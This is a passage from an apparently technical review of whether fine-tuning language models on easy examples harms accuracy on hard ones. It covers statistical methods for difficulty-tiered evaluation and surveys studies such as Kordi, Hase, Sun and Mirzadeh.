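The shares depend on who put the benchmark together and have nothing to do with the model. Suppose fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy by 6 points on easy items, left it unchanged on medium ones and lowered it by 8 points on hard ones. Two benchmarks can then disagree about whether the model improved:

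| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the tier | +6 | 0 | −8 | |
| Shares in benchmark A | 70% | 20% | 10% | +3.4 |
| Shares in benchmark B | 20% | 30% | 50% | −2.8 |

For benchmark A, the overall change is 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−8) = 3.4 points. The same changes in each tier would add up to zero on any benchmark with three hard items for every four easy ones. A reader can't recover the three changes from the +3.4 alone, because a model that improved by 3.4 points in every tier would get the same result.

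The same arithmetic applies to published scores. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on programs it had written itself after planning several different approaches. On Cobalt, a set of competitive programming problems, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 16.6%. The tiers are the benchmark's own:

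| Tier | Problems | Base model | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 104 | 19.0% | 20.0% | +1.0 |
| Medium | 31 | 14.5% | 21.8% | +7.3 |
| Medium-hard | 47 | 14.2% | 15.3% | +1.1 |
| Hard | 61 | 14.8% | 12.0% | −2.8 |
| Very hard | 13 | 7.2% | 5.0% | −2.2 |

Weighted by tier size, the changes average +0.7, which agrees with the reported +0.6 apart from rounding. The base model had solved each training problem at most twice in 64 attempts, so this isn't a case of easy training doing harm. But the small overall gain does combine a large gain in one tier with losses in two others.

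### Setting up the comparison

An evaluator should set the difficulty tiers before training starts, because someone who sets them after seeing the results can often find boundaries that make a loss appear or disappear. The base and fine-tuned models should answer the same items with the same prompt, sampling settings and limit on answer length. For each tier, a useful report gives the number of items, the base model's accuracy, the change in accuracy after fine-tuning and an uncertainty interval for that change.

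Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to remove noise. On a true-or-false question answered in one token, a model with a 55% chance of being right at normal temperature is always right at zero, and one with a 45% chance is always wrong. A drop from 55% to 45% then looks like a complete loss, while a drop from 95% to 55% doesn't show.

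*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how often this matters by comparing Llama 3 8B with its successor, Llama 3.1, on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Temperature-zero runs missed 42% of the questions on which ten sampled answers per model showed a reliable change, and a quarter of the changes that appeared in those runs were within the noise. Averaging several sampled answers per question is therefore safer.

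The comparison also needs a control, a copy of the base model fine-tuned on the same number of examples of mixed difficulty. Without it, a lower score on hard items shows that fine-tuning did harm, but not that easy examples were the reason. A new answer format or a high learning rate could lower the score regardless of the examples' difficulty. If the copy trained on easy examples loses 8 points on hard items and the control loses 7, easiness explains about one point. Hard examples usually have longer solutions, so the control will train on more tokens, and the evaluator should report that difference too. Kordi and colleagues trained each model on a single bin and left mixtures to future work.

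A second control is to run the base model again without any training. Xu, Yan and colleagues did this in *Phantom Gains* (2026) with Qwen3-8B on 200 maths problems, taking one temperature-zero answer per problem. On the second run, the unchanged model failed 9 problems it had solved before and solved 6 it had failed. Most such changes happened because the server was processing many requests at once. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the share of changed results from 8% to 2%. To be attributed to fine-tuning, a loss has to be larger than what this control shows.

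### How many items does a tier need?

Miller treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Liu and colleagues used 50 items at each iGSM level. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 50 items is about 7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points (1.96 standard errors) each way. If two models answer separate sets of 50 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 10 points.

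When both models answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item. Many items are right for both models or wrong for both, and these differences are all zero. Let $b$ be the share of items that go from right to wrong after fine-tuning and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right. The gain is $c - b$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

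Suppose 10% of items go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 5 points. The table shows how many items a tier needs to detect that fall when accuracy is about 50%.

| Comparison | Items for the fall to equal 1.96 standard errors | Items for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 770 | 1,570 |
| Paired, 15% of items change outcome | 230 | 460 |
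| Paired, 25% of items change outcome | 380 | 780 |

The smaller numbers are a bare minimum. If the true fall is exactly 5 points, a tier of that size has only about an even chance of giving a statistically significant result, because the measured fall will be below 5 points about half the time. The last column allows for this by following Miller's sample-size formula, which replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84.

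The share of items that change outcome should be counted rather than assumed. In Cacioli's comparison, 329 of 1,997 questions (16%) changed between temperature-zero runs of the two Llama models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which at 50% accuracy corresponds to about 25% of items changing. A base model and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it may differ less than that.

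By these figures, many published tiers are too small to detect a 5-point loss. Each of Kordi and colleagues' tiers has about 525 questions in BBH, 132 in GSM8K and MATH, and 117 in ARC. Only BBH and the much larger MMLU-Pro reach the required 460. Using three tiers instead of ten would give ARC 390 questions per tier, but would show less detail about how the effect changes with difficulty.

Sampling more answers to each item also helps. Miller divides the variance of the paired difference into three parts:

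$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}.$$

$\omega^2$ reflects how much the true difference between the models varies from item to item. The other terms are the randomness in each model's answers, divided by the number of answers per item. In an example with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. According to Wang, two typical models tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one that averages many answers.

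However, an evaluator who counts ten answers to each of 50 problems as 500 independent results will get an interval that is much too narrow. Treating questions about the same passage of text as independent causes the same error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The problem may be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

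Splitting the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the evaluator checks ten independent tiers at the 95% level, at least one tier has a 40% chance of showing a significant change. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers standard corrections that require stronger evidence for each result as the number of comparisons grows. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by choosing a single comparison in advance, such as the gain on the hardest third of the items.

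These intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues used the same method three times to train a model on its own majority-vote answers, and its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A general claim about training on easy examples therefore needs several training runs as well as enough test items.

### Floors, ceilings and truncated answers

A base model that solves almost no hard items has little accuracy to lose on them. Gurung and colleagues' base model, for example, was right only 0.4% of the time on the 117 hard problems in OJBench, another programming test. Similarly, a base model that already solves 96% of easy items can gain at most 4 percentage points on them.

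Items like these also shrink the measured loss within a tier. On 52% of the questions in Cacioli's Llama comparison, each model was either always right or always wrong in ten attempts. If neither model can solve half of the items in a hard tier, a 10-point loss on the other half appears as a 5-point loss across the tier. When the base model's accuracy in the hardest tier is close to zero or to the score from guessing, the next-hardest tier is a better place to look for a loss.

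The limit on answer length can create a loss or hide one. When a model reaches the limit before giving its final answer, the evaluator counts the item as wrong. Hard items usually need longer answers, so the model reaches the limit on them more often. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on solutions from a stronger one, and it picked up the stronger model's wordy style. The share of its answers that reached the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the study's most effective training method appear to do the most damage.

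Some of the fine-tuned model's losses on hard Cobalt problems may also come from longer answers being cut short rather than from worse programming, because the tier scores were measured with a limit of 8,192 tokens. At that limit, 28% of its answers to Cobalt training problems were cut short, compared with 3% of the base model's. Doubling the limit raised its accuracy on the full test set from 16.6% to 19.8%.

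A model fine-tuned on easy examples with short solutions may write short answers that rarely reach the token limit, while the base model often reaches it on hard items. A tight limit would then lower the base model's score and make the loss look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 20,480 tokens to prevent truncation in their experiments on ordinary maths data. Evaluators can check for this problem by reporting the share of truncated answers for each model in each difficulty tier.

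### When one run of the base model defines the tiers

Suppose the base model has a true pass rate of 0.5 on every item in a test. An evaluator runs the model once and labels the items it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", so the labels depend only on chance. If the evaluator runs the same model again, it will score about 50% on both groups. Compared with the first run, it will seem to have gained about 50 points on hard items and lost about 50 on easy ones.

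This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result that was partly luck tends to be less extreme the next time. Here it makes a loss on hard items more difficult to detect. If fine-tuning lowers the pass rate on the "hard" group from 0.5 to 0.4, the fine-tuned model scores 40% where the base model's first run scored zero, so a real loss of 10 points looks like a gain of 40.

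Taking more samples reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Xu and colleagues found false gains even with 128 answers per problem. The untrained Qwen3-8B failed every attempt at 25 of 60 problems from AIME, a difficult US maths competition, but solved 7 of those 25 at least once when they ran it again. Choosing problems because a model got them right produces false losses instead. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) tests whether help from a stronger model makes a small model, Haiku, fail problems it had already solved. It includes a rerun of Haiku without the help, and attributes the high failure rates on AIME and another very hard test mainly to Haiku's own inconsistency.

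Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 is an example. Of the 454 analysed questions on which Llama 3 scored 20% or less, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Of the 187 on which Llama 3 scored 80% or more, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Taken at face value, these results show that the new version got better at hard questions and worse at easy ones. Cacioli attributes part of this pattern to regression towards the mean, but gains and losses also differed by subject, which regression alone would not explain.

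A fresh run of the base model gives the right comparison. In the example with a true pass rate of 0.5, the base model would score about 50% on the "hard" group and the fine-tuned model 40%, a loss of 10 points. The group would still not be hard in any useful sense, so it is better to define the tiers without using the base model's answers.

### What pass@1 and pass@k add

Most of the scores so far are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over items. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and researchers also call it coverage. For an item with pass rate $s$, pass@1 is $s$ and

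$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k.$$

In practice an evaluator doesn't know $s$. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. Gurung and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem to estimate pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. On the 80 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same model's pass@1 fell from 7.8% to 6.9% after fine-tuning, while its pass@64 rose from 20.0% to 28.0%. For example, suppose a base model solves one of ten hard problems in 80% of attempts and never solves the other nine. Its pass@1 is 8% and its pass@64 is 10%. If the fine-tuned model solves four of the problems in 15% of attempts each and never solves the other six, pass@1 falls to 6% and pass@64 rises to about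 40%.

This model got worse for someone who will read only one answer, which is what pass@1 measures, but much better for someone who can run 64 programs against a set of tests and keep one that works. Pass@k also helps explain a loss. If training on easy examples lowers pass@1 on hard items while pass@k stays the same, the model can still find the solutions, but less often. If both fall, some solutions have become so rare that $k$ attempts no longer find them.

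A steady pass@k doesn't rule out serious harm, though. If an item's pass rate falls from 50% to 10%, pass@64 stays above 99%. Pass@k also means little when a model can guess the answer, because 64 random guesses on a question with ten options include the right one 99.9% of the time.

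## Does the loss appear on real benchmarks?

Fine-tuning on easy questions can also lower accuracy on hard ones in ordinary benchmarks, but not in all of them. The iGSM experiment couldn't settle this because its problems came from a generator. The most detailed evidence comes from Kordi and colleagues (EACL 2026), who divided questions into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Accuracy sometimes fell on questions much harder or much easier than the training questions.

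### Reading the heatmaps

Kordi and colleagues used seven models that already followed instructions. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three were Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. For each of the six datasets, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of the ten bins, for a total of 420 copies. They trained each copy for five passes through its bin.

The results for one model on one dataset form a grid, printed as a heatmap. Each row is a training bin and each column is a test bin, both running from easiest to hardest. A cell gives the gain over base, using the base model's zero-shot score, meaning its accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt. Blue cells are gains and red cells are losses. The diagonal is blank, because there the model would be answering the questions it had trained on. Here is an invented grid with three bins instead of ten:

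| Training bin | Tested on easy | Tested on medium | Tested on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | | +4 | −5 |
| Medium | +3 | | +2 |
| Hard | −4 | +3 | |

Test questions are harder than the training questions in cells to the right of the diagonal and easier in cells to the left. The loss discussed here is the −5 in the top right corner.

In the last column, the copy trained on easy questions lost 5 points and the copy trained on medium ones gained 2. Both copies trained on the same number of questions and took the same test, so the 7-point difference must come from which questions they trained on. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a control trained on mixed difficulties.

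### Results by dataset

The clearest example of training on easy questions failing on hard ones comes from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. Copies of Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but their results quickly worsened on harder bins and were poor from bin 5 upwards. Across the datasets, the largest gains came when training and test questions were of similar difficulty.

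Kordi and colleagues write that accuracy eventually dropped below the zero-shot score in both directions as the difference in difficulty grew. In their introduction they say only that this happens "sometimes", which fits the individual datasets better. On ARC, training changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Qwen models improved moderately even on bins some distance from the one they were trained on. Llama models showed no such transfer for most bins.

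On GSM8K, Qwen and Llama trained on the same questions in the same bins, but only one of them transferred what it had learned, so the model must matter at least there. This complicates one of the study's conclusions. Kordi and colleagues found broadly similar patterns across model families and sizes, and suggest that the cause lies in the data rather than the model.

The reverse failure, in which training on hard examples lowers scores on easy ones, was clearest on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Models trained on its hardest bins scored below the base model on easy questions, and losses appeared whenever the test questions were easier than the training examples. After training on hard examples, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also often improved on hard questions while staying level or getting worse on easy ones.

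The hard-trained copy in the iGSM experiment got worse even on new problems as hard as its training problems. On the real benchmarks, however, hard training often helped with hard questions, and the losses were on easy ones. This train-test mismatch in the opposite direction suggests that a large difference in difficulty can do harm whether the training questions are the easier or the harder ones, so easiness itself may not be the problem. A test made up only of very hard questions, such as AIME, can therefore miss a loss on easy ones.

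### How much noise is in each cell?

Each bin served as both a training set and a test set, and most bins were small. The table shows the resulting number of updates and margin of error for each dataset. The number of updates follows from the batch size of 8 and the five passes. The 95% margin of error is for a single cell and assumes that 15% of answers change, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

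| Dataset | Questions per bin | Training updates | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 76 | 50 | ±9 |
| ARC | 117 | 75 | ±7 |
| GSM8K | 132 | 85 | ±7 |
| MATH | 132 | 85 | ±7 |
| BBH | 525 | 330 | ±3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | 755 | ±2 |

A 5-point loss in one cell would be distinguishable from noise only on BBH or MMLU-Pro. Each heatmap also has 90 cells, so four or five would appear significant at the 95% level by chance alone.

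A steady trend across many neighbouring cells is better evidence than any single cell, but the cells aren't independent, because all nine in a column use the same zero-shot score as their baseline. If the base model did unusually well by chance on the questions in bin 9, every copy would seem to have lost accuracy there. Comparing two copies within a column avoids this problem, because the base score cancels out.

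The training sets may also have been too small for the models to learn much from them. Kordi and colleagues tried two more datasets, one on following instructions and one of graduate-level science questions, each with fewer than 55 examples per bin. They found no meaningful evidence that the models had learned those tasks, and left the results out of the main paper. MuSR's bins are only slightly larger. The same problem could explain the result on ARC. If training on bin 4 doesn't improve accuracy on bin 5, we can't conclude much about difficulty from the lack of improvement on bin 9.

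All the runs used the same random seed, 42, so the heatmaps don't show how much the results would vary with other seeds. Agreement among seven models is some reassurance, but all seven trained and tested on the same bins, so an odd set of questions in one bin could affect them all.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Bins can differ in task as well as difficulty. BBH combines many tasks, and its easiest bin includes short logic expressions such as "( not True ) and True and False". If questions from one task tend to fall in neighbouring bins, a model would do best near its training bin because it had practised the same task. The same could happen with subjects in MMLU-Pro. GSM8K is more uniform, and Qwen's better transfer there fits this explanation, but Llama's failure to transfer does not. Counting each task's questions in each bin would be a simple check.

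Fine-tuning can lower accuracy because of how the training solutions are written, whatever the difficulty of the problems. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned on MATH, using either its final answers or its worked solutions, every model fell well below its zero-shot score. They then replaced the dataset's solutions with correct ones written by Qwen2.5 14B or Llama 3.1 8B, so that each model family could train on text closer to its own style.

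The replacement may also have affected the bins unevenly, because correct samples are harder to get for hard problems. If the problems that neither model solved kept their original solutions, the hard bins contained more of the text that had lowered scores. A copy trained on one of those bins might then do badly on easy problems because of the solutions' writing style. This would affect the hard-to-easy results on MATH much more than the easy-to-hard ones.

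The models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, which is short for a worked solution to a top-level competition problem. This limit could hide part of a loss after easy training. It could also exaggerate a loss after hard training, if a model that had learned to write long solutions ran out of space on easy problems.

None of these problems explains all the results, and MMLU-Pro remains fairly good evidence because its bins are large. The other datasets have small bins, which make it hard to say how large the loss is or exactly where it begins.

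### One added clause

A similar loss had appeared a year earlier in an experiment with far more training examples. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and added harder versions with one or two extra clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the second gives a 25% discount on bills above $10. The correct answer is $31 for the original question, $24 with the first clause and $18 with both.

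With eight worked examples in the prompt, the small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 82.1% on problems with no added clause, 64.8% on those with one and 44.8% on those with two. It was then fine-tuned on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from 50 templates that were not in the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on new one-clause problems and fell on two-clause problems.

Here a train-test mismatch came with a loss, even though the training and test problems differed by only one clause. In Kordi and colleagues' heatmaps, by contrast, scores usually rose in neighbouring bins. The training problems also weren't especially easy for Phi-3.5, which had failed about a third of problems like them before training.

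Lack of variety may partly explain the loss, as it may for iGSM. The 10,000 problems came from 50 templates, with about 200 versions of each question, so the model saw few kinds of reasoning. Training on two-clause problems, or on a mixture, would have helped to show whether difficulty was responsible. Mirzadeh and colleagues added data at only one level of difficulty, so they go too far in taking the result as a sign that more training data won't improve language models' reasoning.

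Putting one-clause problems in the prompt as worked examples, without fine-tuning, did not improve accuracy on two-clause problems compared with using ordinary GSM8K examples.

### The dispute over the statistics

Critics have questioned the statistics in *GSM-Symbolic*, mainly those behind a different claim, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a question change. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88% on the 100 original questions and averaged 82.1% over 50 rewritten sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such differences with a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as an exact value. The scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so the standard error of their average is about 0.48 points, and the difference of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors.

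In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors object that the original 100 questions are a sample too. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. With that error included, the same difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a system that really understood a question would get every renamed version right if it got the original right, so they object to treating each answer as a weighted coin toss. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether a model reasons reliably, but it doesn't tell us whether a measured drop would recur with new questions, which is what a significance test is for.

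The same concern applies to the fine-tuning result. If each template counts as one item and the two-clause test has 100 templates, a score of 44.8% has a standard error of about 5 points. Even in a paired comparison, a fall of a few points from a single training run would be weak evidence of a real loss.

Two-clause problems are also hard for only some models. In the same study, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 95.4% with one added clause and 94.0% with two, so the two sets were about equally easy for that model.

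### Older evidence from sentiment and images

In Lalor and colleagues' sentiment task, more training data lowered two networks' chances of classifying the hardest film reviews correctly. This looks similar, but the training sets were random samples of 100 to 75,000 examples, so they grew without becoming easier. The test had only 134 items, and the decline comes from a curve fitted to the networks' answers. In the study's other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the networks improved more slowly on hard items than on easy ones, without a comparable fall.

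Some of the hardest reviews also have debatable labels. One says that perhaps no film has more literally shown that "the road to hell is paved with good intentions", and its official label is positive. Another calls a film "a sleepy afternoon rental" but also says it "gets the job done", and its label is negative. A better network might predict the opposite label for such reviews more often, and so appear to lose accuracy on hard reviews.

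Studies of image classifiers separate the effects of training on easy and hard examples more clearly. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They counted an image as hard if a network could classify it correctly only after training on that image. Training on easy images barely improved accuracy on hard ones, while training on hard images substantially improved accuracy on both. They suggest that the hard images were more varied and shared some features with the easy ones.

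These networks started without any training on images, so the result shows a failure to transfer from easy to hard, not a loss. They transferred well from hard to easy, unlike in the BBH results.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. To measure robustness to a change in the data, they calculated how far accuracy on a newly collected test set exceeded what accuracy on the original test set would predict. Training on the hardest images gave the most robustness, but lower accuracy on the original test set than training on random images. They didn't report whether training on easy images reduced accuracy on hard ones.

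### Code, planning and larger models

Other studies of language models support parts of the pattern. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) labeled the difficulty of items in six datasets, including programming problems and chess puzzles. Kordi and colleagues report that Ding and Deng's team also found that fine-tuned models did best when the training and test data were equally difficult.

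For code, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, each trained to fill in missing pieces of programs using 5,000 examples from one difficulty tier. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference was 32.7% after easy training, 37.4% after medium and 37.7% after hard. Most of the improvement came from import statements, the lines that load other software. Easy examples were less useful here, but we can't tell from overall scores whether performance on hard items fell.

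*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) comes closer to the question with a planning experiment that trained models on easy problems and tested them on hard ones. An easy problem might need three steps and a hard one five. Every training method except plain SFT improved results on the hard problems. Training on easy problems can therefore help with harder ones, but whether it does may depend on the training method. With plain SFT, results on the hard problems may have fallen or just stayed the same.

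There is less evidence for larger models. *DRIVE* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model for competitive programming and compared its basic recipe with "Twice Hard Learning", which puts extra emphasis on hard problems. The extra emphasis made little difference, changing the five benchmark scores by −0.9 to +2.0 points, but the experiment had no version trained only on easy problems.

Kordi and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models because the pattern was similar from 1 to 14 billion parameters. However, Ai2's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data*, an article about Hase and colleagues' work, reports good easy-to-hard generalization in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two ranges overlap, so model size alone can't explain why the studies disagree.

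## When does easy training help on hard tasks?

The best evidence that easy examples can improve a model's results on hard questions comes from Hase and colleagues. In most of their comparisons, training on easy examples produced at least 70% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard examples did.

### The supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues call their measure the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

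$$\text{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

All three accuracies are on hard test questions. The subscripts show whether the model was trained on easy examples, hard examples or none. Suppose the untrained model scores 40% and the hard-trained model 50%. If the easy-trained model scores 47%, the SGR is 7/10, or 70%. If it scores 38%, the SGR is −2/10, or −20%, and easy training has caused the kind of loss Liu and colleagues found.

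The numerator of the SGR is the easy-trained model's gain over the base model on hard questions, so a positive SGR normally rules out a loss on those questions as a group. The exception is when hard training also lowers the score. If the base model scored 40%, the hard-trained model 36% and the easy-trained model 38%, the SGR would be +50% even though both trained models did worse than the base.

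The experiments covered four datasets. In ARC, easy questions came from grades 3 to 5 and hard ones from grade 8. In a science and maths subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, easy questions were at high school level and hard ones at college level. In GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six or more. The fourth dataset, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

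Hase and colleagues use "fine-tuning" broadly. Their main results come from in-context learning, which puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt without changing the model. They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations and used QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The classifiers and QLoRA were each trained on 160 examples, and QLoRA made only about 12 updates.

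The table gives the in-context results for Llama 2 70B.

| Dataset | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (by grade) | 1,588 | 96% | ±10 |
| MMLU subset | 603 | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | 427 | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | 333 | 79% | ±60 |

Only the ARC figure is precise. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An SGR is hard to estimate when hard training adds little. If hard training adds 5 points, a 2-point error in the easy-trained score moves the SGR by 40 percentage points.

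With QLoRA, the SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on every dataset except GSM8K, where easy training did less well on hard problems.

### Drawing out what the model already knows

Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, and that easy examples can do this about as well as hard ones. For instance, the examples might lead the model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which could work the same way at every level of difficulty.

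A simpler possibility is that the examples only show the model what an answer should look like. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote trivial examples in the same format as the MMLU and StrategyQA questions. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so they conclude that format alone doesn't explain the gains. The result also suggests that difficulty matters somewhat, which fits less well with the idea that easy and hard examples work equally well.

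Easy examples can be better training data for hard questions than hard examples are, if they are cheaper to label or have fewer labelling errors. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label, so the same budget buys 40 easy questions or 20 hard ones. With linear classifiers, the easy set gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. When they assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often, easy data became the better choice on MMLU once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are plausible for specialised subjects, where even experts make many mistakes.

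### Reward models trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied competition maths, where the model has to write out a solution. They counted levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They then fine-tuned Llemma, a model specialised in maths, on either the easy levels or all five.

Leaving out the hard problems cost little. Using the better of two sets of training solutions, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on a test of all five levels after easy training and 35.4% after full training. Without fine-tuning, but with solved examples in the prompt, it scored about 20%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also give separate scores by difficulty:

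| Training problems | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| All levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The difference on the hard levels is about three problems out of 260. Adding hard training problems made no clear difference to scores on hard test problems, though it came with a higher score on easy ones. The comparison doesn't include the base model's score on the hard levels, so it can't show whether easy training raised or lowered that score.

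The paper mainly proposes training a reward model, which scores another model's solutions, on easy problems only. Sun and colleagues expected this to transfer better to hard problems because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The other model writes many solutions to a hard problem, and the reward model's scores weight each one in a vote on the final answer. The advantage over an unweighted vote was larger on harder problems.

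The method also worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and its reward model on introductory problems from a dataset called APPS. With one sampled program per problem, the model solved 3.3% of the harder, interview-level problems. When the reward model chose the program it rated highest of 16, the figure rose to 10.7%. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could score higher than that. A reward model can raise scores by picking out the correct programs that the model sometimes writes.

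Sun and colleagues also used the reward model for further training with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points on easy problems but only 1.1 points on hard ones.

### What later work found

Also in 2024, Ding and colleagues found that the benefits of fine-tuning depended more on matching the difficulty of the training and test data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on seven difficulty tiers of competition maths and of GSM8K, and a small chess model on seven tiers of chess puzzles. Models did best on problems about as hard as those they had trained on, although in chess the benefit extended to tiers further from the training tier.

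However, this study compared each model with one trained on a random mixture of difficulties, not with the base model. Poor results are therefore evidence that mixed training was better, not that easy training did harm.

Later studies did find harm. Kordi and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot score when training and test questions were far apart in difficulty, and Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that performance fell on harder iGSM problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on easier data failed to generalise to harder problems. These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because the experiments differed in several ways.

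### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Basis of the difficulty labels | Training tiers compared | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human judgements and question features | Mainly easy and hard | Untrained model |
| Sun and colleagues | Official competition levels | Levels 1–3 and all levels | Model trained on all levels |
| Ding and colleagues | Human or model results | Seven | Model trained on mixed difficulties |
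| Kordi and colleagues | Results from thousands of models | Ten | Untrained model |
| Liu and colleagues | Number of operations (iGSM) | Single levels | Model already trained on iGSM |

**Size of the gap.** Easy training is less likely to help when the gap in difficulty is larger. Hase and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 2 70B science questions from different school grades as examples before college-level questions. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Kordi and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the gap grew. But third-grade examples still helped on college-level questions, a very large gap by human standards, so the size of the gap can't fully explain when easy training helps.

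School grades and similar human labels are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models, so an "easy" training set chosen by grade may contain many questions that are hard for a model. Kordi and colleagues argue that this may have made transfer from easy to hard tasks look better than it is. Hase and colleagues' data provide some evidence against this. One of their seven measures was based on how much difficulty smaller models had with each question, and easy training still worked well under it, although the measure came from only four models. A fuller test would train one model on the same dataset sorted in two ways, by human labels and by the results of thousands of models.

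A broad hard tier can hide a loss among its hardest questions, just as an overall score can hide a loss in one tier. Kordi and colleagues offer this as a reason for the disagreement. Averaging their ten bins into three would test this explanation without any new training.

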